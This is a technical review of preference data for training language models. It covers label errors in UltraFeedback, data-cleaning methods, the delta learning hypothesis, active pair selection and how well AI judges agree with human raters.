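
*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examines whether UltraFeedback's single label measures general quality or one particular balance between helpfulness and safety. The study compared the responses in 500 random pairs again, using three automatic scores. One came from Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general-purpose reward model trained without UltraFeedback. The other two were the combined score and the safety score from ArmoRM-8B, which scores several qualities separately and then combines them.

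| Scorer | Agreement with UltraFeedback's label |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 73.0 percent |
| ArmoRM-8B, combined score | 74.6 percent |
| ArmoRM-8B, safety score only | 45.2 percent |

The safety score agreed with the labels on 226 of the 500 pairs, where coin flips would agree on about 250. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. The paper concludes that the labels are consistent with a particular tradeoff between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal standard of quality.

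The numbers support a weaker conclusion because the pairs were a random sample, and most UltraFeedback prompts have little to do with safety. A safety score measures almost nothing relevant in a translation or a math problem, so we would expect agreement near 50 percent even if GPT-4 never favored a harmful answer. The five-point gap below chance might reflect a real conflict, but it might also come from something like length, if longer answers win more often and also contain more that the scorer could mark as unsafe. A stronger test would use only prompts where a helpful answer could cause harm.

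None of the four aspects measures safety, so even the full set of sixteen scores would not reveal the tradeoff. Binarization does hide disagreement among the four aspects, as in the pairs that Poddar and colleagues collected. To teach a model when to refuse, a developer needs additional data. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used pairs in which a refusal is the chosen response to a harmful request and the rejected response to a harmless one.

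### Finding wrong labels automatically

Reading 60,000 pairs is impractical, so researchers look for suspect labels by comparing them with a second assessment. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scores UltraFeedback's four responses to each prompt by their similarity to a reference answer written by GPT-4o. It then looks for prompts where these scores diverge from GPT-4's ratings.

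One of those prompts asks who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard* and requests a short answer rather than a full sentence. The correct answer is LaVern Baker.

| Response | UltraFeedback score | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Cher", followed by an unrelated question and answer | 3.25 | 0.22 |
| "LaVern Baker" | 2.75 | 1.0 |
| "Mr. Featherstone", followed by unrelated questions | 3.0 | 0.08 |
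| "Adam Sandler (Confidence: 70%)" | 2.5 | 0.11 |

The only correct response came third. The faulty 10s can't have caused its score of 2.75, because they are in a different field, so GPT-4 misjudged it. Rebuilding the pairs from aspect scores doesn't help here, because it would make "Cher" the chosen response.

The evidence that such labels harm training is suggestive but inconsistent. Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the 1 percent of prompts where the two kinds of score matched best, and separately on the 1 percent where they matched worst. With DPO, the model trained on the best matches won 30.3 percent of MT-Bench comparisons against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the one trained on the worst matches won 25.6 percent, down from 27.8 percent before training. With SimPO, a related training method, the model trained on the worst matches did slightly better, winning 30.9 percent compared with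 30.0 percent for the other.

Similarity to a reference works well for a question with one short answer. A good essay or piece of advice can differ greatly from the reference, so a low similarity score is weak evidence that it is bad. Reward models are therefore a more common check on the labels, and they disagree with many of them. The 73 to 75 percent agreement in *Helpful or Safe?* is close to what *When Data is the Algorithm* found for UltraFeedback with a different reward model. Agreement for three other general datasets was also between 70 and 80 percent. Some of the pairs in disagreement contain nearly identical responses, so neither order is clearly wrong.

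Reward models also make mistakes. When Liu and colleagues used ArmoRM to select data, it often scored responses from Llama 3 8B higher than those from the 70-billion-parameter models. The researchers considered this a bias and manually subtracted 0.1 from all the smaller model's scores, without testing which correction would work best.

### Which cleaning methods help

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. Some methods delete the suspect pairs and others flip them, so that the rejected response becomes the chosen one. For each method, Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B with SFT and DPO on the cleaned and the original data, then compared the two models' responses. For UltraFeedback, the table gives the average score that a separate reward model gave each trained model's responses. The model trained on the original data scored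 4.109.

| Which pairs the method treats as suspect | Delete | Flip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher | 4.189 | 3.991 |
| Reward models trained on the same dataset see the least advantage for the chosen response | 3.889 | 4.114 |
| All of six public reward models prefer the rejected response | 4.050 | 4.020 |
| More than half of the six prefer it | 4.253 | 4.028 |
| The prompt does more to make the chosen response predictable than the rejected one | 3.992 | 4.065 |
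| The prompt makes the chosen response too easy to predict, or doesn't help at all | 3.843 | not tested |
| The prompt is less complex (the 6,000 most complex stay) | 4.001 | not tested |
| The prompt repeats topics (6,000 varied ones stay) | 3.905 | not tested |

Ten of the 13 cleaning methods gave a lower score than no cleaning. The best method deleted every pair in which a majority of the six reward models scored the rejected response higher, and it also had the highest score on the other three datasets. On UltraFeedback, it improved the score with all eight training algorithms that Yeh and Li tried, but with only three of five base models. Mistral 7B, the base model for Zephyr, did slightly worse with it.

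Deleting pairs usually worked better than flipping them. The difference was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where the majority vote gave 8.478 with deletion and 3.179 with flipping, compared with 6.318 without cleaning. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 pairs that the vote had flagged in another dataset, HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Both responses to a prompt like that tend to be generic or made up, and flipping the label doesn't improve them. Some of the flagged labels were also correct, so flipping made them wrong.

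Yeh and Li report a second measure on which cleaning looks much better. They had GPT-4o compare 200 responses from each model trained on cleaned data with those from the model trained on uncleaned data, and on UltraFeedback every method had a "win-tie rate" between 58 and 69 percent. This measure counts a tie as a success, so a model that hadn't changed could score well above 50 percent. It also ranks the methods differently, with the majority vote at 65 percent, behind several others. GPT-4o was also the labeler in one of the cleaning methods, which could favor that method. The reward scores could have a similar problem if the separate reward model shares biases with the six that voted.

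The experiment also can't show how many of the deleted labels were wrong, because nobody knows the correct label for each pair. On UltraFeedback, stricter filtering by the trained reward models made the result steadily worse, from 3.992 with 10 percent of pairs removed to 3.731 with 40 percent removed.

*When Data is the Algorithm* reports a similar problem with strict filtering. Djuhera and colleagues combined five datasets and kept only pairs with good prompts and labels that their reward model supported. A model based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.16 when trained on the resulting 170,000 pairs, barely above the 53.96 it averaged with the Tulu 3 data, and it did worse on coding and on following precise instructions. Adding 17,000 math and coding pairs raised the average to 55.36. Adding another 3,000 pairs on information seeking and reasoning raised it to 56.04, even though their prompts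 were only of average quality. Filtering only for quality can remove kinds of tasks that the model needs to practice.

### What to check before training

These checks would have caught the errors above, or at least shown how common they were:

1. Sort the responses by score and read the critiques of the highest and lowest. A search for overall scores of 10 with low aspect scores would have found many of the faulty cases in UltraFeedback.
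2. Binarize the data with both scores and count how often the chosen response changes. If it changes for half of the prompts, read a sample of those pairs before deciding which score to trust.
3. Remove ties, and keep all the original scores in the file so that others can rebuild the pairs.
4. Compare the text of every prompt with every benchmark planned for evaluation, whatever source the prompt is labeled with. Use whole-question matching for short questions.
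5. Where a prompt has a known answer, compare the chosen response with it. This catches cases like "Cher" without relying on another model's opinion.
6. Have several reward models vote on the labels and delete the pairs that most of them dispute, instead of flipping them. Check which kinds of tasks this removes, and train on the uncleaned data as well to see whether the cleaning helped.
7. Test the trained model on harmful requests separately, since UltraFeedback's scores contain no information about safety.

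## Choosing which responses to compare: the designs that followed

The cleaning methods above start with labeled pairs. Most of UltraFeedback's successors change an earlier step, the choice of which two responses to compare. This choice determines how many responses the labeler has to score and how much the paired responses are likely to differ in quality.

### Five ways to pick a pair

The Titanic example shows how the main methods differ. Its four responses had average scores of 4.5 (A), 3.75 (B), 3.25 (C) and 1.5 (D).

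| Method | Responses to label per prompt | Resulting pair in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | Any of the six possible pairs |
| Best of four against a random other (UltraFeedback) | 4 | A over B, C or D |
| Best against worst of the whole pool | All | A over D |
| Large model against small model of the same family | 0 | The larger model's response wins, even if it is worse |
| Active learning | 2 | Probably A over D, if a reward model predicts the scores well |

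With only four responses per prompt, comparing the best with the worst takes no more labeling than UltraFeedback's rule, but the labeling grows with the number of responses. Melikidze and colleagues collect 30 responses to each prompt, so a judge has to score about 1.8 million responses to cover every UltraFeedback prompt. Active learning and pairing large models with small ones are both attempts to get a similarly wide gap between the compared responses with far less labeling.

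### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used no judge in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They proposed that preference training depends mostly on the difference, or delta, between the two responses. In their view, the chosen response doesn't need to be better than what the model being trained already writes, as long as it is better than the rejected one in some useful way.

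This would not work with SFT, because a model trained to imitate worse responses becomes worse. In DPO, whatever the two responses have in common largely cancels out, so the model learns mainly from their differences.

The clearest demonstration uses the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B originally averaged 5.9 per response. After SFT on responses with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81.1 and turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs brought the average down to 1.1, and pairing three headings with three left it at 6.1. The model had learned to add headings, but not how many to use. Length, or any other feature that regularly separates chosen from rejected responses, could also grow far beyond its level in the training data.

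The first effects on general quality were much smaller. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 64.5. In another test, they used the 8B model's own responses as the chosen ones and the 3B model's as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 64.3, while training on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2.

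The larger test used the Allen Institute's Tulu 3. Its developers had collected responses to 271,000 prompts from strong models such as Llama 3.1 70B and had GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues put the cost at about $10,000. They kept the prompts and the starting model but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from a smaller one.

| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks |
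|---|---|
| None (Tulu 3 8B after SFT) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 data, labeled by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.5 on the same benchmarks, hardly better than the model it helped to train. GPT-4o rated its responses 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the chosen responses in the Tulu 3 data. About a third of the total gain from the best pair came from AlpacaEval 2, which an LLM judge scores. The gains in math, where answers are right or wrong, were also large, and the MATH score rose from 31.2 to 42.6.

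Model size is a crude label, because the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the same pairs, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5 percent of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels brought no overall benefit, with an average of 62.9 compared with 63.4 for the size rule.

Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the average gap in GPT-4o's ratings grew to about 0.55 points, and then leveled off. The gap in the Tulu 3 data is past that point too, which may be why the cheaper data could match them. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the model worse. In both cases DPO reduced the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. They suspect that this does most harm when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training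 then steers it away from good answers.

### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each model is a vector that sorts inputs into two classes, and a perfect model has the vector θ*. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and θ*. Write α₀, α_c and α_r for the cosines of that angle for the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher. Training moves the student toward the chosen teacher and away from the rejected one, and the student starts to improve if

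κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · s > 0

The first term is the useful signal. It grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student nears perfection. In the second term, s measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. It is positive if the chosen teacher shares more of the student's mistakes than the rejected teacher does.

Suppose the cosines are 0.8 for the student, 0.6 for the chosen teacher and 0.4 for the rejected one, which correspond to accuracies of about 80, 70 and 63 percent. The useful signal is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student improves as long as s is below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so s is close to zero. Training still has to stop before the student picks up the teachers' errors.

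The argument depends on the errors being unrelated. This is reasonable for random vectors, but language models learn from overlapping text and may share many mistakes. Two models of the same family may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with accuracy, which the experiments below address.

### Olmo 3 and the failed update of UltraFeedback

Developers soon used delta learning to train models they released. Melikidze and colleagues name two, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. For the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers took chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B.

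They had first tried to modernize the UltraFeedback recipe behind Tulu 3 and Olmo 2, with newer models writing the responses and GPT-4.1 replacing GPT-4o as judge. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the results for a 7B development model:

| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| Olmo 2 data | 55.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer responding models and GPT-4.1 as judge | 55.4 | 47.5 |
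| The same, with weak models always among the responders | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst response as the rejected one | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| GPT-judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 | 49.8 |

A better judge and better responses brought no overall gain. The updated data raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge, by 12 points over the Olmo 2 data, so the update would have looked successful on that benchmark alone, but scores for knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following fell. The developers say there was no overall gain because nearly all the newer models were good, so the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. They improved the results by making the rejected responses worse.

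The final mixture combines both kinds of pair because the developers found their benefits complementary. Most of the evidence for this comes from BigBenchHard, a set of reasoning tasks. The score on it rose from 49.5 with the Qwen3 pairs alone to 66.9 with the combination, and this gain accounts for about 70 percent of the difference in average scores.

Both methods favored long answers. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs, the chosen response was longer by more than about 540 tokens. For chat and multi-turn prompts, the developers therefore kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some math scores after DPO, but the later reinforcement learning worked better when it started from the model with shorter answers. The finished dataset has about 260,000 prompts, including 22,303 from UltraFeedback with new responses and labels.

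### When the pair reveals which model wrote the answer

Pairs from one large and one small model bring back a problem that UltraFeedback's developers tried to avoid by including several sizes of the same model: DPO can succeed by learning to recognize the writer. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how strong this shortcut is. Take a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as bullet points, and let p_c and p_r be the shares of the two models' responses that have it. Someone who sees only this feature can guess the chosen response with accuracy

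½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

If the large model uses bullet points in 70 percent of its responses and the small one in 30 percent, someone who uses bullet points to guess which model wrote a response will be right 70 percent of the time. More data from the same two models won't change this. A more varied pool of models makes bullet points a weaker clue, unless the judge itself rewards them. In that case, they predict the label however many models write the responses.

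Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from Olmo 2 1B's preference data but replaced the responses. The original responses came from many models and were labeled by an LLM judge, while each new dataset used responses from a single pair of models. The original data raised Olmo 2 1B's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, whereas the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The researchers also trained six chat models from other developers to prefer Qwen3 4B's responses over Qwen3 0.6B's. Three got worse, and the other three stayed the same or gained much less than with the original data.

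Some evidence suggests that the shortcut is to blame. With single-pair data, the models ranked the chosen response above the rejected one during training about 27 percentage points more often than with the original data, but their benchmark results didn't improve to match. Length is an obvious clue in some of the pairs. Qwen3 4B, for example, wrote the longer response 82 percent of the time. The Olmo 2 pairs barely differed in length but still gave poor results. For one of them, a simple classifier that saw only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, scored 83 percent at telling chosen from rejected answers to math problems, where guessing would score 50. For another pair, it separated them perfectly.

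Curci and colleagues then drew responses from nine models and ranked them by the models' benchmark scores instead of using a judge. This raised the average score for three of the four trained models. In the best case, the gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. The results remained well below those with the original, judged data, so using a variety of models solves only part of the problem.

These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, whose single pairs matched judged data for both Tulu 3 8B and Olmo 2 7B. Curci and colleagues mostly trained smaller models or ones that had already had full chat training, and they used no benchmark with an LLM judge. Neither difference clearly explains why math scores rose in one study and not in the other. Curci and colleagues also did not test whether changing the responses' formatting would restore performance, so their explanation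 is plausible but unproven. A developer who wants to use a single pair should compare it with a varied set on the model they plan to train.

### ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues look for pairs with a wide gap in a large and varied pool, while asking the judge to score only two responses per prompt. Their system, ActiveUltraFeedback, works through the prompts in batches of 64:

1. Thirty open-weight models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer each prompt. Each follows a random principle for helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty, as in UltraFeedback. The researchers left out the principle that asks for a confidence percentage, because a judge might mark down answers that express doubt.
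2. A reward model estimates the quality of every response. It consists of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model. Their average is the estimate r, and their standard deviation σ is the uncertainty. Each response gets a range from r − βσ to r + βσ, where β sets how cautious the system is.
3. A selection rule uses these ranges to pick two responses.
4. The judge, Qwen3 235B, scores both on UltraFeedback's four aspects. The one with the higher average becomes the chosen response.
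5. The 20 networks train on the pairs collected so far, and the next batch starts.

The judge scores one response at a time with a single digit and no explanation. The researchers average the possible digits, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, so 60 percent on a 4 and 40 percent on a 5 give a score of 4.4. This nearly eliminates ties. When they let the judge reason first, it put all its probability on one digit for every response to 88 percent of the prompts, and many ties returned.

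An invented example shows how the two new selection rules work:

| Response | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.8 to −0.2 |
| D | 0.0 | −1.2 to 1.2 |

DeltaUCB picks the pair of responses that could have the widest gap. B's range has the highest upper end and D's has the lowest lower end, so DeltaUCB compares B with D, even though the gap between the estimates themselves is widest for A and C. The judge's verdict then improves the least certain estimates.

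Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) adds randomness to the choice. It draws a random value from each response's range and takes the response with the highest value, then draws again and takes the one with the lowest. In the example, this always pairs A or B with C or D, but the exact pair varies from draw to draw.

Earlier active-learning methods gained little here. Two of them try to select the best responses, so they tend to pair one excellent answer with another. With one of these methods, the judge's scores averaged 4.86 for the chosen responses and 4.58 for the rejected ones, compared with 4.75 and 1.97 with DRTS.

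### How the methods compare

Melikidze and colleagues used each method to build a dataset from UltraFeedback's prompts, then trained Tulu 3 8B on each dataset with DPO. They also trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a reward model recognizes better responses. GSM8K contains school math problems, and IFEval contains instructions where a program can check whether the model followed them. The table shows gains over the base model on a scale from 0 to 1.

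| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | IFEval | Mean of the four | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | +0.030 | +0.055 | +0.039 | +0.025 | +0.037 | +0.295 |
| Random pair | +0.077 | +0.056 | +0.024 | +0.028 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback's rule, new responses | +0.072 | +0.039 | +0.037 | −0.001 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Best against worst | +0.289 | +0.150 | +0.022 | −0.016 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
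| Large against small (Qwen3 32B over 0.6B) | +0.316 | +0.130 | +0.055 | +0.047 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DRTS | +0.259 | +0.143 | +0.055 | +0.050 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.281 | +0.137 | +0.040 | +0.025 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

UltraFeedback's rule did no better than a random pair, even though it needs twice as many labels. All four methods that seek a wide gap have much higher mean scores, but AlpacaEval 2 accounts for between 51 and 65 percent of their gains. GSM8K and IFEval, which need no judge, together account for 21 percent of the gain for DRTS and only 1 percent for best against worst. On those two tests, the original UltraFeedback pairs did as well as DeltaUCB. The wide-gap methods clearly lead to answers that an LLM judge rates higher, but their advantage in math and instruction-following is small or absent.

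Pairing responses from a large and a small model produced the best chat model but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the reward model's poor performance to a lack of variety. This fits Curci and colleagues' account, since a reward model trained on responses from only two models can learn to tell them apart and be of little use on text from other sources.

The figures for the two new methods may also be partly due to luck. Over five runs with different random seeds, the mean gain was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still far above random pairs. But on RewardBench 2, the five-run averages were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the single result for random pairs. The researchers tuned some settings separately for chat models and reward models, which might explain part of the drop. The advantage for reward models is uncertain until someone repeats the comparison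 with several seeds for every method.

The benefit of a selection method also depends on the training algorithm. With SimPO instead of DPO, random pairs gained 0.166, UltraFeedback's rule and DRTS each gained 0.181, and large against small gained 0.145. A developer who uses SimPO therefore has much less reason to use a sophisticated selection method.

Melikidze and colleagues also varied the pool of models for DRTS. The 15 largest models alone gave a gain of 0.017, compared with 0.073 for the 15 smallest and 0.090 for the five largest and five smallest together. This agrees with the Olmo 3 developers' experience that a pool of uniformly strong models makes poor preference data.

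Active selection saves more labeling than computing. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better chat models than 60,000 random pairs. But 30 models still have to answer every prompt. For UltraFeedback's prompts, this took about 600 GPU hours, as much as scoring all the responses. The method makes most sense where labels are expensive, such as when the labelers are human experts.

### Responses from the model in training

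On-policy data avoid the problem of recognizable writers, because the same model writes both responses in a pair. Any regular difference in style between chosen and rejected responses then comes from the judge's choices. But a model's answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so developers have to discard many prompts to get pairs with a clear gap in quality.

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe this approach in *LLM-jp-4* for a family of Japanese models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They sampled four responses to each prompt from the SFT version of the model they were about to train. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and the best and worst became a pair. They kept a pair only if the best response scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2 points. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than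 1.5 times as long as the other. For prompts about safety, the judge used a separate five-point scale, so it didn't have to combine harm and helpfulness in one score. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one.

The judge had already written the reasoning and most of the answers in the SFT data, and had filtered them by its own ratings. The responses it scored for DPO therefore came from models that had learned to imitate it.

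*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a similar design with a proprietary judge, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The developers, who had no money for human labels, sampled four responses per prompt from their own SFT models and ranked them by a combination of the judge's scores, the language of the reasoning, and length. From 60,850 prompts they got 12,204 pairs for the 8B model and 14,679 for the 30B model, about one pair for every four or five prompts. They also found that a judge doesn't always favor wordy responses. On the 8B model, responses written under a plain system prompt beat those written under a "verbose" one for 54 percent of prompts and lost for 20 percent.

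Index SLM's developers scored sampled responses for the small language model with their own reward model and had people construct and label the instruction-following pairs (*Index SLM Technical Report*, 2026). *Jais 2* (2026), about a family of Arabic models, reports using more than 200,000 pairs and an unnamed "frontier LLM" as judge.

### Reasons for replacing GPT-4

Cost is one reason. Geng and colleagues compare the $10,000 cost of labeling the Tulu 3 data with a method that needs no labels and uses about 6 percent as much computing to generate responses. They also wanted a method that would work when no stronger model is available to act as a teacher or judge.

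For LLM-jp-4, the main reason was legal. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms are similar. Meta's Llama licenses require certain names for models trained on Llama's output. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues wanted to release their models and data without such conditions and to let outsiders repeat every step, so they used only models with open-source licenses to build training data. They also reject datasets that other people made with a restricted model, even if the dataset has a permissive license. This excludes UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled.

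Curci and colleagues also mention that length, formatting and resemblance to the judge's own writing can bias an LLM judge. Replacing GPT-4 for reasons of cost or licensing doesn't remove this problem. The LLM-jp-4 rules allow gpt-oss-120b because of its license, but it is still an OpenAI model, and so is GPT-5.4, which scored the finished models' conversations.

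## Checking AI labels against human labels

Whichever model does the labeling, developers need some way to tell whether its labels are any good. The usual yardstick is human labels, and a claim that AI feedback is "better than human feedback" can mean four different things:

| Meaning | Question | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often do the labels match people's choices? | The labeler and the people may make the same mistake, such as trusting a confident tone |
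| Consistency | Does the labeler give the same verdict when asked again, or with the responses in the other order? | A labeler that always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent |
| Correctness | Where there is a right answer, does the labeler pick the response that gives it? | Most requests for advice or writing have no right answer |
| Training value | How good is a model trained on the labels? | Someone has to evaluate that model, and it is often another LLM judge |

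High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that labels will work well in training. Suppose two labelers each depart from people's choices a quarter of the time. The first makes its mistakes at random. If people prefer response A to response B with probability p, this labeler picks A with probability

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

When p is 0.9, this gives 0.7. The preference is weaker than it should be, but A is still preferred to B, so a reward model trained on enough pairs will learn the right order. The second labeler makes all its mistakes on pairs where the worse response is longer. More pairs from this labeler only reinforce the error, even though its agreement rate is the same as the first labeler's.

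### GPT-4 and three students

Cui and colleagues had three undergraduate and graduate students compare the responses in 400 pairs and mark each comparison as a win, tie or loss. Only 100 of the pairs came from UltraFeedback. The other 300 came from the test sets of AlpacaEval, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, so the results are more about GPT-4 as a judge in general than about UltraFeedback's labels. With three possible verdicts, random guessing would give 33 percent agreement.

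| Judge | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Majority of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 59.1 | 68.6 |
| Annotator 1 | | 58.1 | 54.7 | 60.3 |
| Annotator 2 | 58.1 | | 55.4 | 63.3 |
| Annotator 3 | 54.7 | 55.4 | | 62.0 |

GPT-4 agreed with a single student annotator on 59.7 percent of pairs on average, and the students agreed with each other on 54.7 to 58.1 percent. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so GPT-4 agreed with the students about as often as they agreed with each other.

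Cui and colleagues take the 68.6 percent to mean that GPT-4 reflects people's collective preferences better than their individual ones. The same would be true of an ordinary annotator, because a majority vote removes some of the noise in individual choices. Suppose four equally reliable judges each give the best verdict 75 percent of the time and otherwise pick one of the other two at random. Any two of them will agree on 59 percent of pairs. Each will agree with the majority of the other three on 69 percent, leaving out pairs where those three all disagree. These figures almost exactly match GPT-4's results, so GPT-4 agrees with the students about as often as we would expect a fourth student to.

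The annotators have lower figures than GPT-4 in the last column, but they were compared with different panels, so this doesn't show that GPT-4 did better. GPT-4 was compared with a panel of the three annotators, while each annotator was compared with a panel of the other two and GPT-4. A fair test would add a fourth person and compare both that person and GPT-4 with the same three annotators.

The agreement rates also count it as a full disagreement when one rater picks a winner and the other declares a tie. For training data, this matters less than a reversal, where people prefer one response and GPT-4 prefers the other. The students declared more ties than GPT-4 did, so some of the disagreement probably comes from ties rather than reversals.

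### Predicting human choices with a reward model

A reward model gives a broader test of agreement, because it can score any number of existing human comparisons. The earlier results for Cui and colleagues' reward models compared two ways of using GPT-4's scores. Training one on UltraFeedback alone shows how far AI labels go without human help:

| Human-labeled test set | UltraFeedback only | Human-labeled data added | Was training data from the same collection added? |
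|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 65.1 | 65.2 | No |
| Anthropic Helpful | 66.7 | 71.0 | Yes |
| OpenAI Summarization | 66.8 | 74.0 | Yes |
| Stanford SHP | 68.4 | 73.7 | Yes |
| Average | 66.8 | 71.0 | |

The model trained only on GPT-4's labels averaged 66.8 percent, compared with 60.1 percent for the best earlier open reward model that Cui and colleagues could test on all four sets. Adding human labels raised the average to 71.0 percent. Almost all of that gain came from the three test sets drawn from the same collections as the added data, so the model apparently learned what those particular crowdworkers and Reddit users liked.

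Scores near 100 percent are unrealistic here because the human choices are noisy, but there is still room to improve on 71. Meta's unreleased reward model for Llama 2, which is about five times as large, scored 72.0 on Anthropic Helpful, 75.5 on summaries and 80.0 on SHP.

### Consistency and correctness

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) measured consistency by having Qwen3 32B judge each of more than 200,000 pairs 32 times, with the responses in random order. On average, 91.9 percent of the votes on a pair went to the same response for general requests, and 88.1 percent for summaries. A judge that flipped coins would score about 57 percent, since one response always gets at least half the votes. They point out that this consistency doesn't show whether people would agree with the verdicts.

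Correctness varies much more between judges. JudgeBench is a test made of pairs of answers to hard questions, where one answer is right and the other wrong. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, list these accuracies for two OpenAI models and for a reward model of their own:

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 |
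| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |

GPT-4o, which labeled the Tulu 3 data, did hardly better than guessing on JudgeBench's knowledge and reasoning questions. The o3-mini model works through a problem before it answers, which seems to help most when a judge can derive the solution. The small reward model did best on questions that depend on knowing a fact. Current models probably do better than these judges from 2024 and 2025, but the older models produced many of the labels that people still train on. JudgeBench is also deliberately hard, so a judge that fails on it may still be reliable on ordinary requests.

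Cui and colleagues ran a similar small check on coding, math and logic questions, where GPT-4 gave their trained models more losses and fewer ties than the students did. An expert worked out the right answers and counted a tie when both responses were right or both were wrong. This gave the models 42.1 percent wins, 26.3 percent ties and 31.6 percent losses, close to the students' verdicts. These percentages match 8, 5 and 6 out of 19, so the check may have covered as few as 19 questions. Similar totals also don't show that the students and the expert agreed on individual questions.

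### Early comparisons of trained models

The best-known early comparison is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, which compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to those of the supervised fine-tuned model 71 percent of the time, about the same as the 73 percent for the RLHF model. The RLAIF model did better on requests designed to provoke harmful replies, where raters judged 88 percent of its responses harmless, compared with 76 percent of the RLHF model's.

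In *AlpacaFarm*, published the same year, crowdworkers rated the model trained on human labels higher than the one trained on GPT-4's labels. The labeling prompt, task and models all differed from Google's, and any of these differences could explain the opposite result.

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues compared whole datasets and found that Tülu 2 did better when trained on UltraFeedback than on Anthropic's human-labeled HH data, which has more than twice as many pairs. This was good evidence for choosing UltraFeedback but weak evidence that AI labels are better than human ones, because the datasets also differed in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses.

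### What a fixed budget buys

The studies above leave out cost or mention it separately. Banerjee and colleagues ask what a developer should buy with a fixed budget. They price a human-labeled pair at $1.30 and a synthetic pair at about one cent for general requests and two cents for summaries. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human-labeled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic pairs for general requests.

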